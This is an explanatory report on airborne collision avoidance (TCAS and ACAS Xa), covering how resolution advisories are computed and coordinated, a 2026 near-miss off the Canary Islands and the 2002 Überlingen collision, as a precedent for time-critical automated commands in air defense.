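# TCAS Resolution Advisories as a Precedent for Time-Critical Automated Commands in Air Defense

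## What the collision-avoidance system is, and what kind of command it gives

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a device on airliners that warns pilots of other aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells them to climb, descend or hold their height. It finds the other aircraft through their transponders, radio units that answer queries with an identity code and an altitude. TCAS works independently of air traffic controllers, and if a controller and TCAS give a pilot opposite orders, international rules require the pilot to follow TCAS. Machines rarely have that authority over a trained professional, which makes TCAS a natural precedent to examine for air defense, where computers recommend or order the firing of weapons.

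At about 01:23 UTC on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus A321XLR from Recife to Madrid and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 from Madrid to São Paulo were flying toward each other near the Canary Islands, on the same airway at about 36,000 feet. They were in darkness, roughly 70 nautical miles off the coast of Western Sahara, according to Aero Corner's *Iberia and Air Europa Jets Take Evasive Action in Head-On Atlantic Near-Miss* (2026). TCAS ordered the Iberia crew to descend and the Air Europa crew to climb. The Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, until the system indicated that the conflict was over. The controllers' union SPICA gave the press those figures in a statement, which is the basis of La Voz de Lanzarote's *An anti-collision system avoided an incident between two planes* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and both flights continued to their destinations.

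How close the two aircraft came to colliding is unknown. Spain's civil aviation accident commission, the CIAIAC, has opened an investigation, but its opening notice gives only the order of events. FlyMag's *Opposite-Direction Conflict at FL360 Triggers Dual TCAS Advisories Over Atlantic* (2026) notes that it omits the cause, the distance at which the aircraft passed, and the time to collision that TCAS had calculated. The two height changes add up to 900 feet, but this isn't the miss distance, since the aircraft may not have manoeuvred at the same instant and may also have been separated horizontally. The CIAIAC does not appear to have published an interim report by early December 2026. The encounter is therefore good evidence that TCAS issued matching orders and that both crews obeyed them, but weaker evidence that those orders prevented a collision.

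### Why the last defense is separate from the controller

Aircraft seldom need collision avoidance. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), the European air traffic organisation's handbook on these systems, describes three layers of protection. Long before a flight, planners design routes that keep traffic apart and limit how many aircraft may enter a piece of airspace at once. During the flight, controllers assign heights, routes and timings to keep aircraft a prescribed minimum distance apart. Collision avoidance is the third layer, for when planning and control have both failed.

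At the height where the Iberia and Air Europa jets met, controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are at the same level, a controller has to keep them apart along the route or to the side of it until one changes height. That is harder over an ocean, where radar-type surveillance and radio coverage are thinner than over land, as SPICA complained after the incident. Investigators still have to find out what went wrong. FlyMag lists possible causes, including conflicting height clearances, a misheard instruction that nobody caught, poor coordination between control sectors and a communications failure.

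Most of the items on that list are failures of the control system itself, which is why the airlines wanted a defense that did not depend on it. A controller who puts two aircraft on the same level by mistake may not notice, or may be unable to reach the crews in time. Ground computers can warn the controller of a developing conflict, but the controller still has to radio the crews before they can act on the warning.

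The older way to prevent collisions is for pilots to watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them, which they call "see and avoid". In the early days of flying, it was the only method. Cloud can keep a pilot from seeing the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL says the method can also fail after a sighting, because the pilot sees the other aircraft too late or misjudges its position or movement, or because the other aircraft maneuvers in a way that defeats the attempt to avoid it.

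TCAS takes no data from ground stations or from the aircraft's own navigation equipment, but it is not fully independent. It relies on the same transponders that controllers use and cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or switched off. Because TCAS operates separately from air traffic control, a controller ordinarily learns that it has issued an order only when the pilot reports it by radio, and until then may keep giving instructions to the same aircraft. Those instructions can contradict the TCAS order, as they did in 2002 over Überlingen in southern Germany, where one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS and two aircraft collided.

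Spanish controllers described the system that stopped the July encounter as the last safety barrier, the one that remains when the earlier ones fail (Fumero, 2026, *Detectan a tiempo que un Airbus y un Boeing iban a chocar*). Their union has no obvious motive to overstate the system's value, since the system's commands take precedence over its members' instructions.

### From the first idea to a legal requirement

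The airline industry began work on an airborne system in 1955. A year later John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed measuring danger in time instead of distance, an idea TCAS still relies on. Dividing the distance between two aircraft by the speed at which it is shrinking gives roughly the time left until the closest point of approach, when they will be nearest to each other if both keep to their paths. Two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so when they are eight miles apart they have 30 seconds. An aircraft catching up with another at 60 knots takes eight minutes to close the same gap. An alarm set to a fixed distance would therefore come far too late in the first case or far too early in the second.

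A month after Morrel's paper, on 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The pilots had been steering around weather and did not see each other. The accident prompted airlines and authorities to work on a collision-avoidance system, but by the early 1960s they had concluded that the technology was not advanced enough to go beyond a concept. Manufacturers built prototypes in the late 1960s and early 1970s that worked when test pilots flew staged encounters, but in the crowded airspace around airports they would have produced so many unnecessary alarms that crews would have stopped believing them. A more promising design followed in the mid-1970s, using replies from the transponders that aircraft already carried for radar control.

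Two more accidents led Congress to make the system compulsory. In 1978 a Boeing 727 and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 137 people on board and seven on the ground. The airliner's crew were responsible under their clearance for keeping the Cessna in sight and failed to do so. The Cessna had also left its cleared path. Three years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing TCAS. In 1986 a light aircraft strayed into controlled airspace over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and collided with a DC-9. The two aircraft's relative positions had kept each crew from seeing the other. The collision killed 82 people, 15 of them on the ground, and Congress then required TCAS on larger passenger aircraft.

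The American requirement took full effect at the end of 1993, for airliners with more than 30 passenger seats. Europe followed in 2000. A collision near New Delhi in 1996, which killed 349 people, had strengthened the case for a worldwide rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, introduced one in the early 2000s. European rules now cover turbine-engined civil aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off or have more than 19 passenger seats.

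Twelve years passed between the FAA's decision to develop TCAS and the American deadline, and the developers spent part of that time testing the equipment in ordinary traffic. In an early trial, they fitted prototypes to two Boeing 727s in scheduled service and placed the displays out of the pilots' sight. Trained observers watched the alerts instead, so the developers could see how the system behaved before any crew had to act on it.

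Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) is ICAO's name for the standard, and TCAS is the equipment that most aircraft carry to meet it. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, and its version for large aircraft gained approval for European airspace in March 2025, alongside the current version of TCAS.

### Two alerts, two kinds of display

TCAS issues two alerts, usually one after the other. The traffic advisory (TA) alerts pilots to nearby traffic and requires no manoeuvre. Pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible order, but they are not supposed to climb or descend based on the TA alone. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), which gives the pilot a vertical speed to fly or avoid. RAs for airliners never include turns. The Iberia crew received a TA and then an RA to descend.

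In practice, pilots must follow the second alert, the RA, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The word "advisory" is therefore misleading, and EUROCONTROL's definition of RAs as manoeuvres "recommended to the pilot" also makes them sound optional. The name describes what the equipment can do, since it cannot force the pilot to comply, and the obligation comes from the rules.

The TA is a status display and the RA is a command display, a distinction that matters well beyond aviation. A status display shows the situation and leaves the choice of action to the person, while a command display shows what to do. The TA gives the crew the other aircraft's approximate position and relative height, and they must judge whether it is a threat, which way it will go, and what to do about it. With an RA, the computer has already worked this out, and the crew receives the result as a spoken word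 such as "climb" and a range of vertical speeds on the instruments. TCAS I, a simpler version for smaller aircraft, gives only TAs. TCAS II, the version that airliners carry and the one meant here by "TCAS", gives both.

The two kinds overlap a little in the cockpit. A TA is also a mild instruction, since it alerts the crew to be ready. The traffic display stays on during an RA, so the pilot who receives the order can still see a rough picture of the situation that produced it.

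TCAS gives pilots an order instead of just a better picture of the traffic, partly because they have little time to choose for themselves. The July encounter shows another reason. The two aircraft were flying level toward each other at the same height, so even a perfect status display would have shown both crews the same symmetrical scene, with nothing to determine which should climb and which should descend. If both had climbed 450 feet, they would still have been at the same height. The two TCAS units avoided this through coordination, a data exchange that gives the two RAs opposite senses, one upward and one downward.

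This second reason applies less often than the Canary Islands case might suggest. EUROCONTROL reports that in encounters involving aircraft with TCAS, both aircraft receive an RA only 16 percent of the time. In 80 percent, only one of the pair receives an RA, and in the remaining 4 percent, the other aircraft has no TCAS. When only one crew manoeuvres, the case for an order rests mostly on speed and on the computer's better estimate of where the other aircraft will be.

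### What it means for the machine to override a person

People who say that TCAS "overrides the human" may mean any of three things, and the differences decide what the precedent can support.

They may mean that the machine's order outranks another person's order, as when a pilot hears "climb" from TCAS and "descend" from the controller. The precedence rule, under which TCAS comes first, determines which instruction the pilot obeys. Crews do receive both kinds of instruction at once. On 18 May 2025, near Madrid, a controller told one of two crews to climb faster to avoid the traffic ahead. The crew then received an RA and, while carrying out the manoeuvre, received further instructions from the controller, according to preliminary data in *Serious incident to the planes Cessna 510 registered F-HIMC operated by Priv'air*, a notice from France's accident investigators, the BEA.

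They may also mean that the order overrides the recipient's own judgement. Suppose no controller has spoken, and the pilot sees lights ahead and believes the other aircraft will pass safely. The pilot should follow the RA anyway. There is good reason for this, since people easily misjudge the position and motion of another aircraft. But it is a larger claim than precedence over the controller, because a controller may not know that an RA exists, whereas the pilot has the RA, the instruments and the view from the window. The exception for endangering the aircraft applies here, which leaves some room for the pilot's judgement.

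Or they may mean that the machine acts by itself. With an ordinary RA, though, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, and if the pilot does nothing, the aircraft stays on its path. (Some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre through the autopilot, a later addition to the system.) Both crews in July had a duty to comply, but they kept full control of their aircraft throughout and could have ignored their orders.

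Air defense raises the same question under similar time pressure. A ballistic missile near the end of its flight can cover more than a kilometre every second, so if a radar identifies one 30 kilometres away, the operator, the person who supervises or fires the weapon, has less than half a minute. No one can gather and check all the relevant information in that time, and the computer that tracks the target may recommend firing before the operator has understood what it is. If a superior has ordered the battery to hold fire, someone must have decided beforehand whether the recommendation takes precedence over that order. If the operator suspects the target is a friendly aircraft, the question is whether the recommendation should take precedence over that doubt, and someone else's life depends on the answer. Some air-defense systems also have an automatic engagement mode, in which the system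 fires at targets that meet preset criteria unless the operator stops it.

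## How an advisory is computed, shown and coordinated between two aircraft

TCAS measures the distance and height of another aircraft, works out how fast both are changing, and repeats the calculation about once a second. According to EUROCONTROL, it does not take into account what the controller has told either crew or what the pilots intend.

### Finding a threat

A modern transponder broadcasts a 24-bit address, unique to its aircraft, once a second. TCAS receives the address and uses it to query the transponder, which replies with its altitude. The delay between query and reply gives the distance. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's vertical speed by timing how long it takes to pass through successive altitude steps of 25 or 100 feet, depending on the transponder. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing. This system of individually addressed queries, called Mode S, also carries the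 messages that two TCAS units exchange.

Bearing is the weakest measurement, with an error that is usually no more than 5 degrees but can exceed 30. Even a 5-degree error puts an aircraft five nautical miles away about 2,700 feet to one side of its true position, whereas its height is accurate to within 100 feet. RAs for airliners therefore never include turns. The bearing error also means that TCAS often can't distinguish a true collision course from a near miss, so it calculates the remaining time as if the two aircraft were going to collide.

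TCAS normally tracks aircraft out to 14 nautical miles. In crowded airspace, the units send fewer and weaker queries to avoid overloading the radio frequencies, and the range can shrink to about 4.5 miles without any indication to the crew. Slower traffic near airports partly compensates for this. At 500 knots, the highest closing speed TCAS can handle below 10,000 feet, 4.5 miles still leaves 32 seconds, which is enough for an RA at those heights but too little for a full-length TA.

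Morrel's formula, distance divided by closing speed, works badly when one aircraft drifts slowly toward another. At a closing speed of 60 knots, an alarm set to 35 seconds would not sound until the aircraft were 0.58 nautical miles apart, and a turn by either of them could then bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore shortens the distance before dividing:

time = (r − D²/r) / v

Here r is the distance between the aircraft, v is their closing speed, and D is a safety distance that increases with altitude. Above 20,000 feet, D is 1.1 nautical miles for an RA. In the 60-knot case, the formula now gives 35 seconds when the aircraft are 1.43 miles apart. For two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 960 knots, the correction only moves the alarm from 9.33 miles to 9.46. If two converging aircraft are already within D of each other, the result is zero or negative, and they meet the time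 condition however slowly they are closing.

TCAS also applies a height test. At most cruising altitudes, the other aircraft meets it if it is within 700 feet vertically or if the two will reach the same height within 35 seconds. The time limit is 25 seconds when TCAS's own aircraft is flying level. For example, one airliner is cruising while another climbs toward it at 2,500 feet per minute, with a clearance to stop 1,000 feet below. The climbing aircraft can receive an RA when it is about 1,460 feet below, but the cruising aircraft cannot receive one until the gap is about 1,040 feet, when the climb should be almost over. The shorter limit spares the cruising crew a needless RA and makes it more likely that the first RA goes to the crew already changing height.

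The last filter, which does use the bearing, withholds the RA if TCAS has a reliable estimate that the aircraft will pass more than D apart horizontally. TCAS stops using this filter as soon as it detects a manoeuvre by either aircraft, because the estimate is then no longer reliable.

The thresholds vary with altitude:

| Own altitude | TA: time to closest approach | RA: time to closest approach | D for an RA | Height difference that triggers an RA | Vertical distance the RA aims for |
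|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | no RA | – | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 600 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 ft | 600 ft |
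| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 800 ft | 700 ft |

These numbers are a compromise. Longer warning times would protect against more collisions but also produce more needless alarms, because earlier predictions are more often wrong. TCAS issues no RAs close to the ground, because following an order to descend could take the aircraft into terrain and any order could distract the crew at a critical moment.

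In the Überlingen collision, the advisories came close to the nominal times in the table. One of the aircraft, a Boeing 757 flying at 36,000 feet, received its TA 50 seconds before the collision and its RA 36 seconds before, compared with nominal times of 48 and 35 seconds. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs this timing from the flight recorders.

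Most TAs never become RAs. In airline data that EUROCONTROL collected, short- and medium-haul aircraft had about 215 TAs for every RA, and long-haul aircraft had about 95. A sudden manoeuvre can produce an RA with no TA before it.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once TCAS has identified a threat, it chooses the sense of the RA. It calculates where its own aircraft would be at the closest point of approach after a climb or a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and normally picks whichever gives the greater vertical distance. However, it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the opposite sense gives enough room, which means 600 feet at most cruising altitudes. Crossing orders are unintuitive for pilots, who may feel that TCAS is sending them toward the other aircraft. They are also rare. Of 1,242 initial RAs that radars recorded over a year in the busiest part of European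 airspace, only three included the word "crossing".

TCAS then selects the mildest order that still provides the required distance. For an aircraft already climbing or descending, this is often "level off", which made up 64 percent of the recorded initial RAs. That phrase replaced an earlier one that some pilots had misunderstood. The orders to climb and descend that the two crews received near the Canary Islands are less common.

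After issuing an RA, TCAS checks every second whether it is working. It can call for a faster climb or descent, reverse the RA's direction, or relax the RA once the aircraft are far enough apart vertically. In the European data, about five out of six initial RAs needed no change. The average RA lasted 25 seconds.

### What the crew sees and hears

A loudspeaker in the cockpit announces each alert and each change to an RA. These are the main announcements in version 7.1, the current version of TCAS:

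| Spoken words | What the pilot does | Vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| "Traffic, traffic" | Looks for the other aircraft and prepares for an RA | No change |
| "Monitor vertical speed" | Stays out of the forbidden range | No change |
| "Level off, level off" | Stops climbing or descending | Zero |
| "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" | Climbs or descends | 1,500 ft/min |
| "Climb, crossing climb" or "Descend, crossing descend" | Climbs or descends through the other aircraft's height | 1,500 ft/min |
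| "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | Continues the present climb or descent | Present rate, at least 1,500 ft/min |
| "Increase climb" or "Increase descent" | Climbs or descends faster | 2,500 ft/min |
| "Climb, climb NOW" or "Descend, descend NOW" | Changes direction | 1,500 ft/min |
| "Clear of conflict" | Returns to the controller's clearance | As needed |

A red arc on the instruments marks the vertical speeds to avoid, and a green arc marks the speeds to fly. If a level aircraft receives "climb, climb", red covers every descent and every climb slower than 1,500 feet per minute, and green starts at 1,500. For "monitor vertical speed", the instruments show only a red arc, because the pilot doesn't have to change anything. Some Boeing 737s show the advisory on the artificial horizon instead, with a red outline around the nose positions to avoid and no green area. On the traffic display,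 the symbol for the other aircraft changes from a yellow circle to a red square.

TCAS does not explain its order to the crew. The traffic display shows which aircraft caused the RA and roughly where it is, but not the predicted miss distance or why TCAS chose a climb over a descent. TCAS also gives no confidence figure, and "Climb, climb" sounds the same whether the two aircraft would have collided or passed half a mile apart. It compares a climb with a descent but announces only the one it selects. The crew cannot tell from the words or the markings whether the other aircraft also has an RA.

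These omissions make it hard for pilots to judge whether an order is sound. They also save time and, in a coordinated encounter, keep the two crews from picking the same direction.

Pilots should begin to respond within 5 seconds, changing their vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity (0.25 g). At 500 knots, raising the nose by only about 2 degrees is enough to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the advisory reverses direction or calls for a faster climb or descent, pilots have 2.5 seconds to respond and should use a third of a g. A weak response may leave too little room between the two aircraft, and an excessive one may create a conflict with a third.

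TCAS assumes the same 5-second delay and quarter-g acceleration when it predicts the result of a climb or a descent. A pilot who responds late therefore flies a different path from the one TCAS used to choose the advisory, and crews often depart from the standard response.

### How two aircraft get opposite orders

Before choosing a sense, a TCAS unit checks whether it has received a message from the other aircraft. If it hasn't, it picks the sense that suits the geometry and sends the other unit a restriction over the Mode S data link. If the first unit has chosen to climb, for example, the restriction is not to pass above, and the second unit must select a downward sense. Both units repeat their messages at least once a second while the RA lasts, and each sets the strength of its own RA independently. EUROCONTROL calls the term "coordination" potentially misleading because the units transmit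 their intended maneuvers without negotiating.

In the vast majority of coordinated encounters, one unit detects the threat slightly before the other and selects a direction, and the second unit then selects the opposite one. If both detect the threat at the same moment, they may both select a climb. Only the unit with the higher 24-bit address then changes its RA. This can happen on the next one-second cycle, so a crew may hear "climb, climb" followed almost at once by "descend, descend NOW".

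The address doesn't indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb. Any fixed ranking would do, provided that both units use it and no two aircraft share an address. Occasionally someone programs a transponder with the wrong address, and if it matches that of a nearby aircraft, the two TCAS units ignore each other. The ranking usually also determines which unit can start a reversal later in the encounter, if the geometry changes and the first orders stop working. The unit with the lower address can start it, and the other has to follow.

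TCAS can issue an RA against any aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude, but it can coordinate the RA only if the other aircraft also has a working TCAS that its crew has not switched to give only TAs. In encounters with several aircraft, which account for less than 1 percent of RAs, TCAS coordinates with each aircraft separately.

### Four ways an encounter can end

Suppose two airliners are flying level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from a collision. TCAS orders aircraft A to climb and aircraft B to descend. A crew that follows the standard response takes 5 seconds to react. At a quarter g, the aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and moves 39 feet in that time. It covers another 672 feet in the remaining 26.9 seconds, for a total of about 710 feet.

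| Aircraft A | Aircraft B | Vertical separation after 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys and climbs | Obeys and descends | 1,420 ft |
| Obeys and climbs | Stays level | 710 ft |
| Obeys and climbs | Does the opposite and climbs | 0 ft |
| Stays level | Stays level | 0 ft |

The 1,420 feet is a maximum because it assumes that both crews keep climbing or descending for the full 35 seconds. If both crews obeyed, the aircraft would be 600 feet apart after about 19 seconds, and TCAS could then issue a command to level off. This may be why the Iberia and Air Europa jets moved only 500 and 400 feet.

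In most encounters only one aircraft receives an RA, so one crew's response must be enough to produce the 600 feet of vertical separation that TCAS aims for. A crew that responds within 5 seconds exceeds that target, but each further second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet. A crew that waits 10 seconds gains only about 585 feet.

If A is climbing, B's crew can get 1,420 feet of separation by descending, 710 by doing nothing, or none by climbing, which cancels out A's manoeuvre. If both aircraft climb, a four-second head start gives only 100 feet of separation. TCAS may order a reversal when it detects that the aircraft are still converging, although version 7.0 could fail to do so in this situation.

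In this example, it does not matter which aircraft climbs and which descends, because they would also pass 1,420 feet apart if both crews did the opposite of what TCAS told them. If B stayed level, A would get the same separation by climbing as by descending. Obeying is therefore the best choice if the other crew obeys, and as good as any other manoeuvre if the other aircraft keeps to its path. Obeying fails only when the other crew manoeuvres against its own RA. The benefit of following an RA therefore depends partly on what the other pilots can be expected to do. In most real encounters, the aircraft are not at exactly the same height, so the geometry also favours one direction.

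### ACAS Xa: a table in place of rules

Engineers wrote the rules and thresholds of TCAS by hand. ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, instead uses a table of scores that a computer calculates in advance. For each combination of five quantities, the table gives a score for every possible action, including doing nothing. The quantities are the time to the closest point of approach, the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and the RA already on display.

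To build the table, the designers needed a model of how encounters develop. Pilots don't always respond in the same way, and other aircraft may turn, climb or level off, so the model gives a probability for each situation that could follow from the present one. The designers also assigned a penalty to each outcome. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) describes a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for an alert. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

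The computer then finds the best actions by dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem backward from its end. At the closest point of approach, the cost is simply that of a near-collision or of a safe pass. One step earlier, the cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the average cost of the situations it could lead to, assuming the best choice in each of them. In symbols:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

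Here s is the present situation, a is an action and c is its immediate cost. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, the sum runs over all possible next situations, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in each. The computer repeats this calculation until it has filled the table.

In an invented example, a near-collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. An alert is then worth issuing when it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one in a thousand. But if an alert one second later would work nearly as well, waiting may be better because the threat might disappear. Someone still has to decide how many needless alarms are acceptable to prevent one collision. Here the designers have to write that judgement down as a penalty, whereas TCAS spreads it over dozens of thresholds.

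In flight, ACAS Xa estimates a range of likely positions and speeds for each aircraft to allow for measurement errors. It looks up each action's scores for those estimates, adds penalties for circumstances such as nearness to the ground, and selects the action with the lowest total. The same inputs always produce the same advisory. Pilots see similar displays, hear nearly the same words and respond in the same way as with TCAS.

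A table is harder to check than a set of rules. According to Cleaveland and colleagues, the core table has at least half a trillion cases, too many to verify directly. They instead proved that under certain conditions a pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near-collision, even if the other aircraft makes the worst possible moves. An order is safe if it keeps the aircraft within those conditions. The proof needs a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile one.

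In simulations, ACAS Xa is moderately safer than TCAS and issues far fewer alerts. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), which allowed ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS, reports that ACAS Xa would reduce the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 percent compared with TCAS version 7.1, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

European tests gave a similar result. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used radar data from more than 12 million flight hours to generate realistic encounters, and ran both systems through them. When pilots followed their RAs, ACAS Xa was 16 to 24 percent safer than TCAS. The higher figure applies when the other aircraft also broadcasts its satellite position. TCAS left 4.9 percent of the collision risk that would exist without any collision-avoidance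 system, and ACAS Xa left between 3.7 and 4.2 percent. So for every thousand collisions that would otherwise occur, ACAS Xa would prevent roughly 7 to 12 more than TCAS.

ACAS Xa did even better when one of the two pilots failed to follow an RA, with a gain of about 47 percent. It also issued about 60 percent fewer RAs.

TCAS was still slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. It also issued RAs in 97 percent of very close encounters, against 85 percent for ACAS Xa. The encounters without an RA all involved very slow convergence, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. But a crew using ACAS Xa may sometimes pass very close to another aircraft without receiving an RA. All these figures come from simulations in which most of the modeled pilots responded exactly as the standard expects.

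ACAS Xa has been approved faster than it has been adopted. ICAO's amendment took effect in November 2022, but in April 2025, a month after the European approval, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in European airspace. Some of the avionics still needed approval, and the date when manufacturers would have equipment to sell was uncertain. Airlines may have started using ACAS Xa since then. Any changeover is likely to be slow because at least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS. The two systems are designed to coordinate with each other.

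## The Überlingen collision: a crew with two opposite orders

Shortly after 11:30 p.m. on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The Tu-154, operated by Bashkirian Airlines, was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The Boeing, with two pilots, was flying cargo for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft had the same model of TCAS, and both units worked as designed.

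The two aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at a right angle. They were over Germany, but Germany had delegated this airspace to the Swiss air navigation company Skyguide, whose control centre in Zurich was handling both flights. No other aircraft was using their radio frequency. The night was moonless, with good visibility above the clouds.

### The last 50 seconds

The BFU reconstructed the collision from the flight recorders, the cockpit voice recorders, radio recordings and radar data. The crash destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but investigators recovered data about both aircraft from a damaged memory chip in the Tu-154's TCAS computer. The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

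| Time | Seconds to collision | Tu-154 | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TA | TA |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | Controller begins ordering a fast descent to 35,000 ft | – |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | Controller finishes, pilot begins the descent, RA: "climb, climb" | RA: "descend, descend" |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | – | Captain disconnects the autopilot and starts down |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | Copilot points out the order to climb | – |
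| 21:35:03 | 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | – |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | – | RA: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:12 | 20 | Controller gives a wrong position for the Boeing | – |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | – | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | RA: "increase climb" | – |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

Five men were in the Tu-154's cockpit. The pilot flying sat on the left and was making his second supervised trip to Barcelona. An instructor, the airline's chief pilot, sat on the right and handled the radio. The airline's documents listed the pilot flying as commander, but the aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The BFU concluded that the instructor was in command, so "the captain" below means the instructor. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind the pilot flying. The other two were a navigator and a flight engineer.

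The Boeing appeared on the Tu-154 crew's TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away, and they discussed its position and altitude. Six seconds before the traffic advisory, the pilot flying said he could see it, then pointed out that the display showed a height difference of zero. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tu-154. Their copilot had just handed over the controls to go to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

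The controller took almost eight seconds to say his first order. Before he had finished, the captain of the Tu-154 told the pilot flying to descend. The pilot pushed the control column forward just as the controller stopped speaking and TCAS announced "climb, climb". The copilot said, "It says climb." The captain replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. "Descend?" asked the copilot.

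Six seconds after the RA, the pilot flying pulled the column back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. He may have been responding late to TCAS or to the copilot, although the BFU thinks he was only adjusting his rate of descent. A second later the controller repeated his order, which ended the discussion in the cockpit. The captain acknowledged it, and the pilot pushed the column forward again.

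Meanwhile the Boeing's captain was following his own RA, at first while his copilot was out of his seat. Twelve seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he reached the required descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. By the time TCAS issued an RA to descend faster, the copilot had returned and spotted the other aircraft. The captain increased the rate to about 2,600 feet per minute.

Both aircraft were descending at similar rates, so the vertical gap between them did not widen. Eight seconds before the collision, they were 1.5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. TCAS issued an advisory for the Tu-154's crew to climb faster, and the copilot repeated that the system was commanding a climb. TCAS did not reverse either crew's advisory because its programmed conditions for a reversal were not met. In the last two seconds, the Boeing's captain pushed his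 control column fully forward. The Tu-154's pilot pulled his back and applied full thrust, but his aircraft was still descending when the Boeing's tail fin hit its left wing.

### Two orders that would each have worked

The controller first told the Tu-154's crew to descend before TCAS told them to climb, as Learmount reported from the inquiry's early findings. The controller then repeated the order after the RA. Many accounts reverse this sequence, saying that the crew received the RA first and then obeyed a contrary order from the controller. FlightGlobal's later *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* can be read that way, since it describes the crew as ignoring their RA and carrying out the controller's instruction instead.

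When TCAS issued the command to climb, the captain had already accepted an order to descend and his aircraft was starting down. Following the RA meant reversing a manoeuvre he had just commanded, against the instruction of the controller responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. Nobody can test this assumption, but it is plausible. The crew had been watching the Boeing and had reacted to the TA, so they were probably expecting to manoeuvre, and an RA with no competing instruction would have given them a direction.

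The controller's order was late, but it would have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Tu-154 was about 1,100 feet below that level when the two paths crossed. Choosing the Tu-154 to descend was also reasonable, because its planned route already included a descent to 35,000 feet a little later.

EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would also have passed at a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed their first RAs accurately. The recorded start of the Boeing's descent suggests that, at the rate TCAS first ordered, it would have passed nearly 700 feet below the Tu-154 even if the Tu-154 had stayed level.

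TCAS had directed the Boeing to descend only because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tu-154. The controller had instead ordered the Tu-154 to descend. Both solutions were workable, but neither allowed for the other. Anyone checking either order on its own would have found little wrong with it. The danger arose because the Boeing followed TCAS while the Tu-154 followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

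### Why the captain kept descending

The BFU gives three possible explanations for the captain's decision and doesn't choose between them. He may have trusted controllers too much to question their instructions. He may have doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from them. Or he may not have known enough about TCAS to realise that the other crew would normally receive the opposite order.

The third possibility would make his decision much easier to understand. A pilot who thinks an RA concerns only his own aircraft could reasonably assume that the other aircraft will stay at its altitude and that he can avoid it by either climbing or descending. If he is already descending, continuing looks faster and safer than reversing. But if the other crew has also been told to descend, continuing is the worst thing he can do. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned on the recording that the other crew might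 have been told to descend.

The controller also explained his order. He told the crew that he had crossing traffic, and they could already see an aircraft approaching at their own height. His instruction showed them that somebody on the ground had noticed the same problem and decided how to solve it, whereas TCAS gave them only two words and a range of vertical speeds. When the controller repeated the order more emphatically, the captain had further reason to think that obeying it was right.

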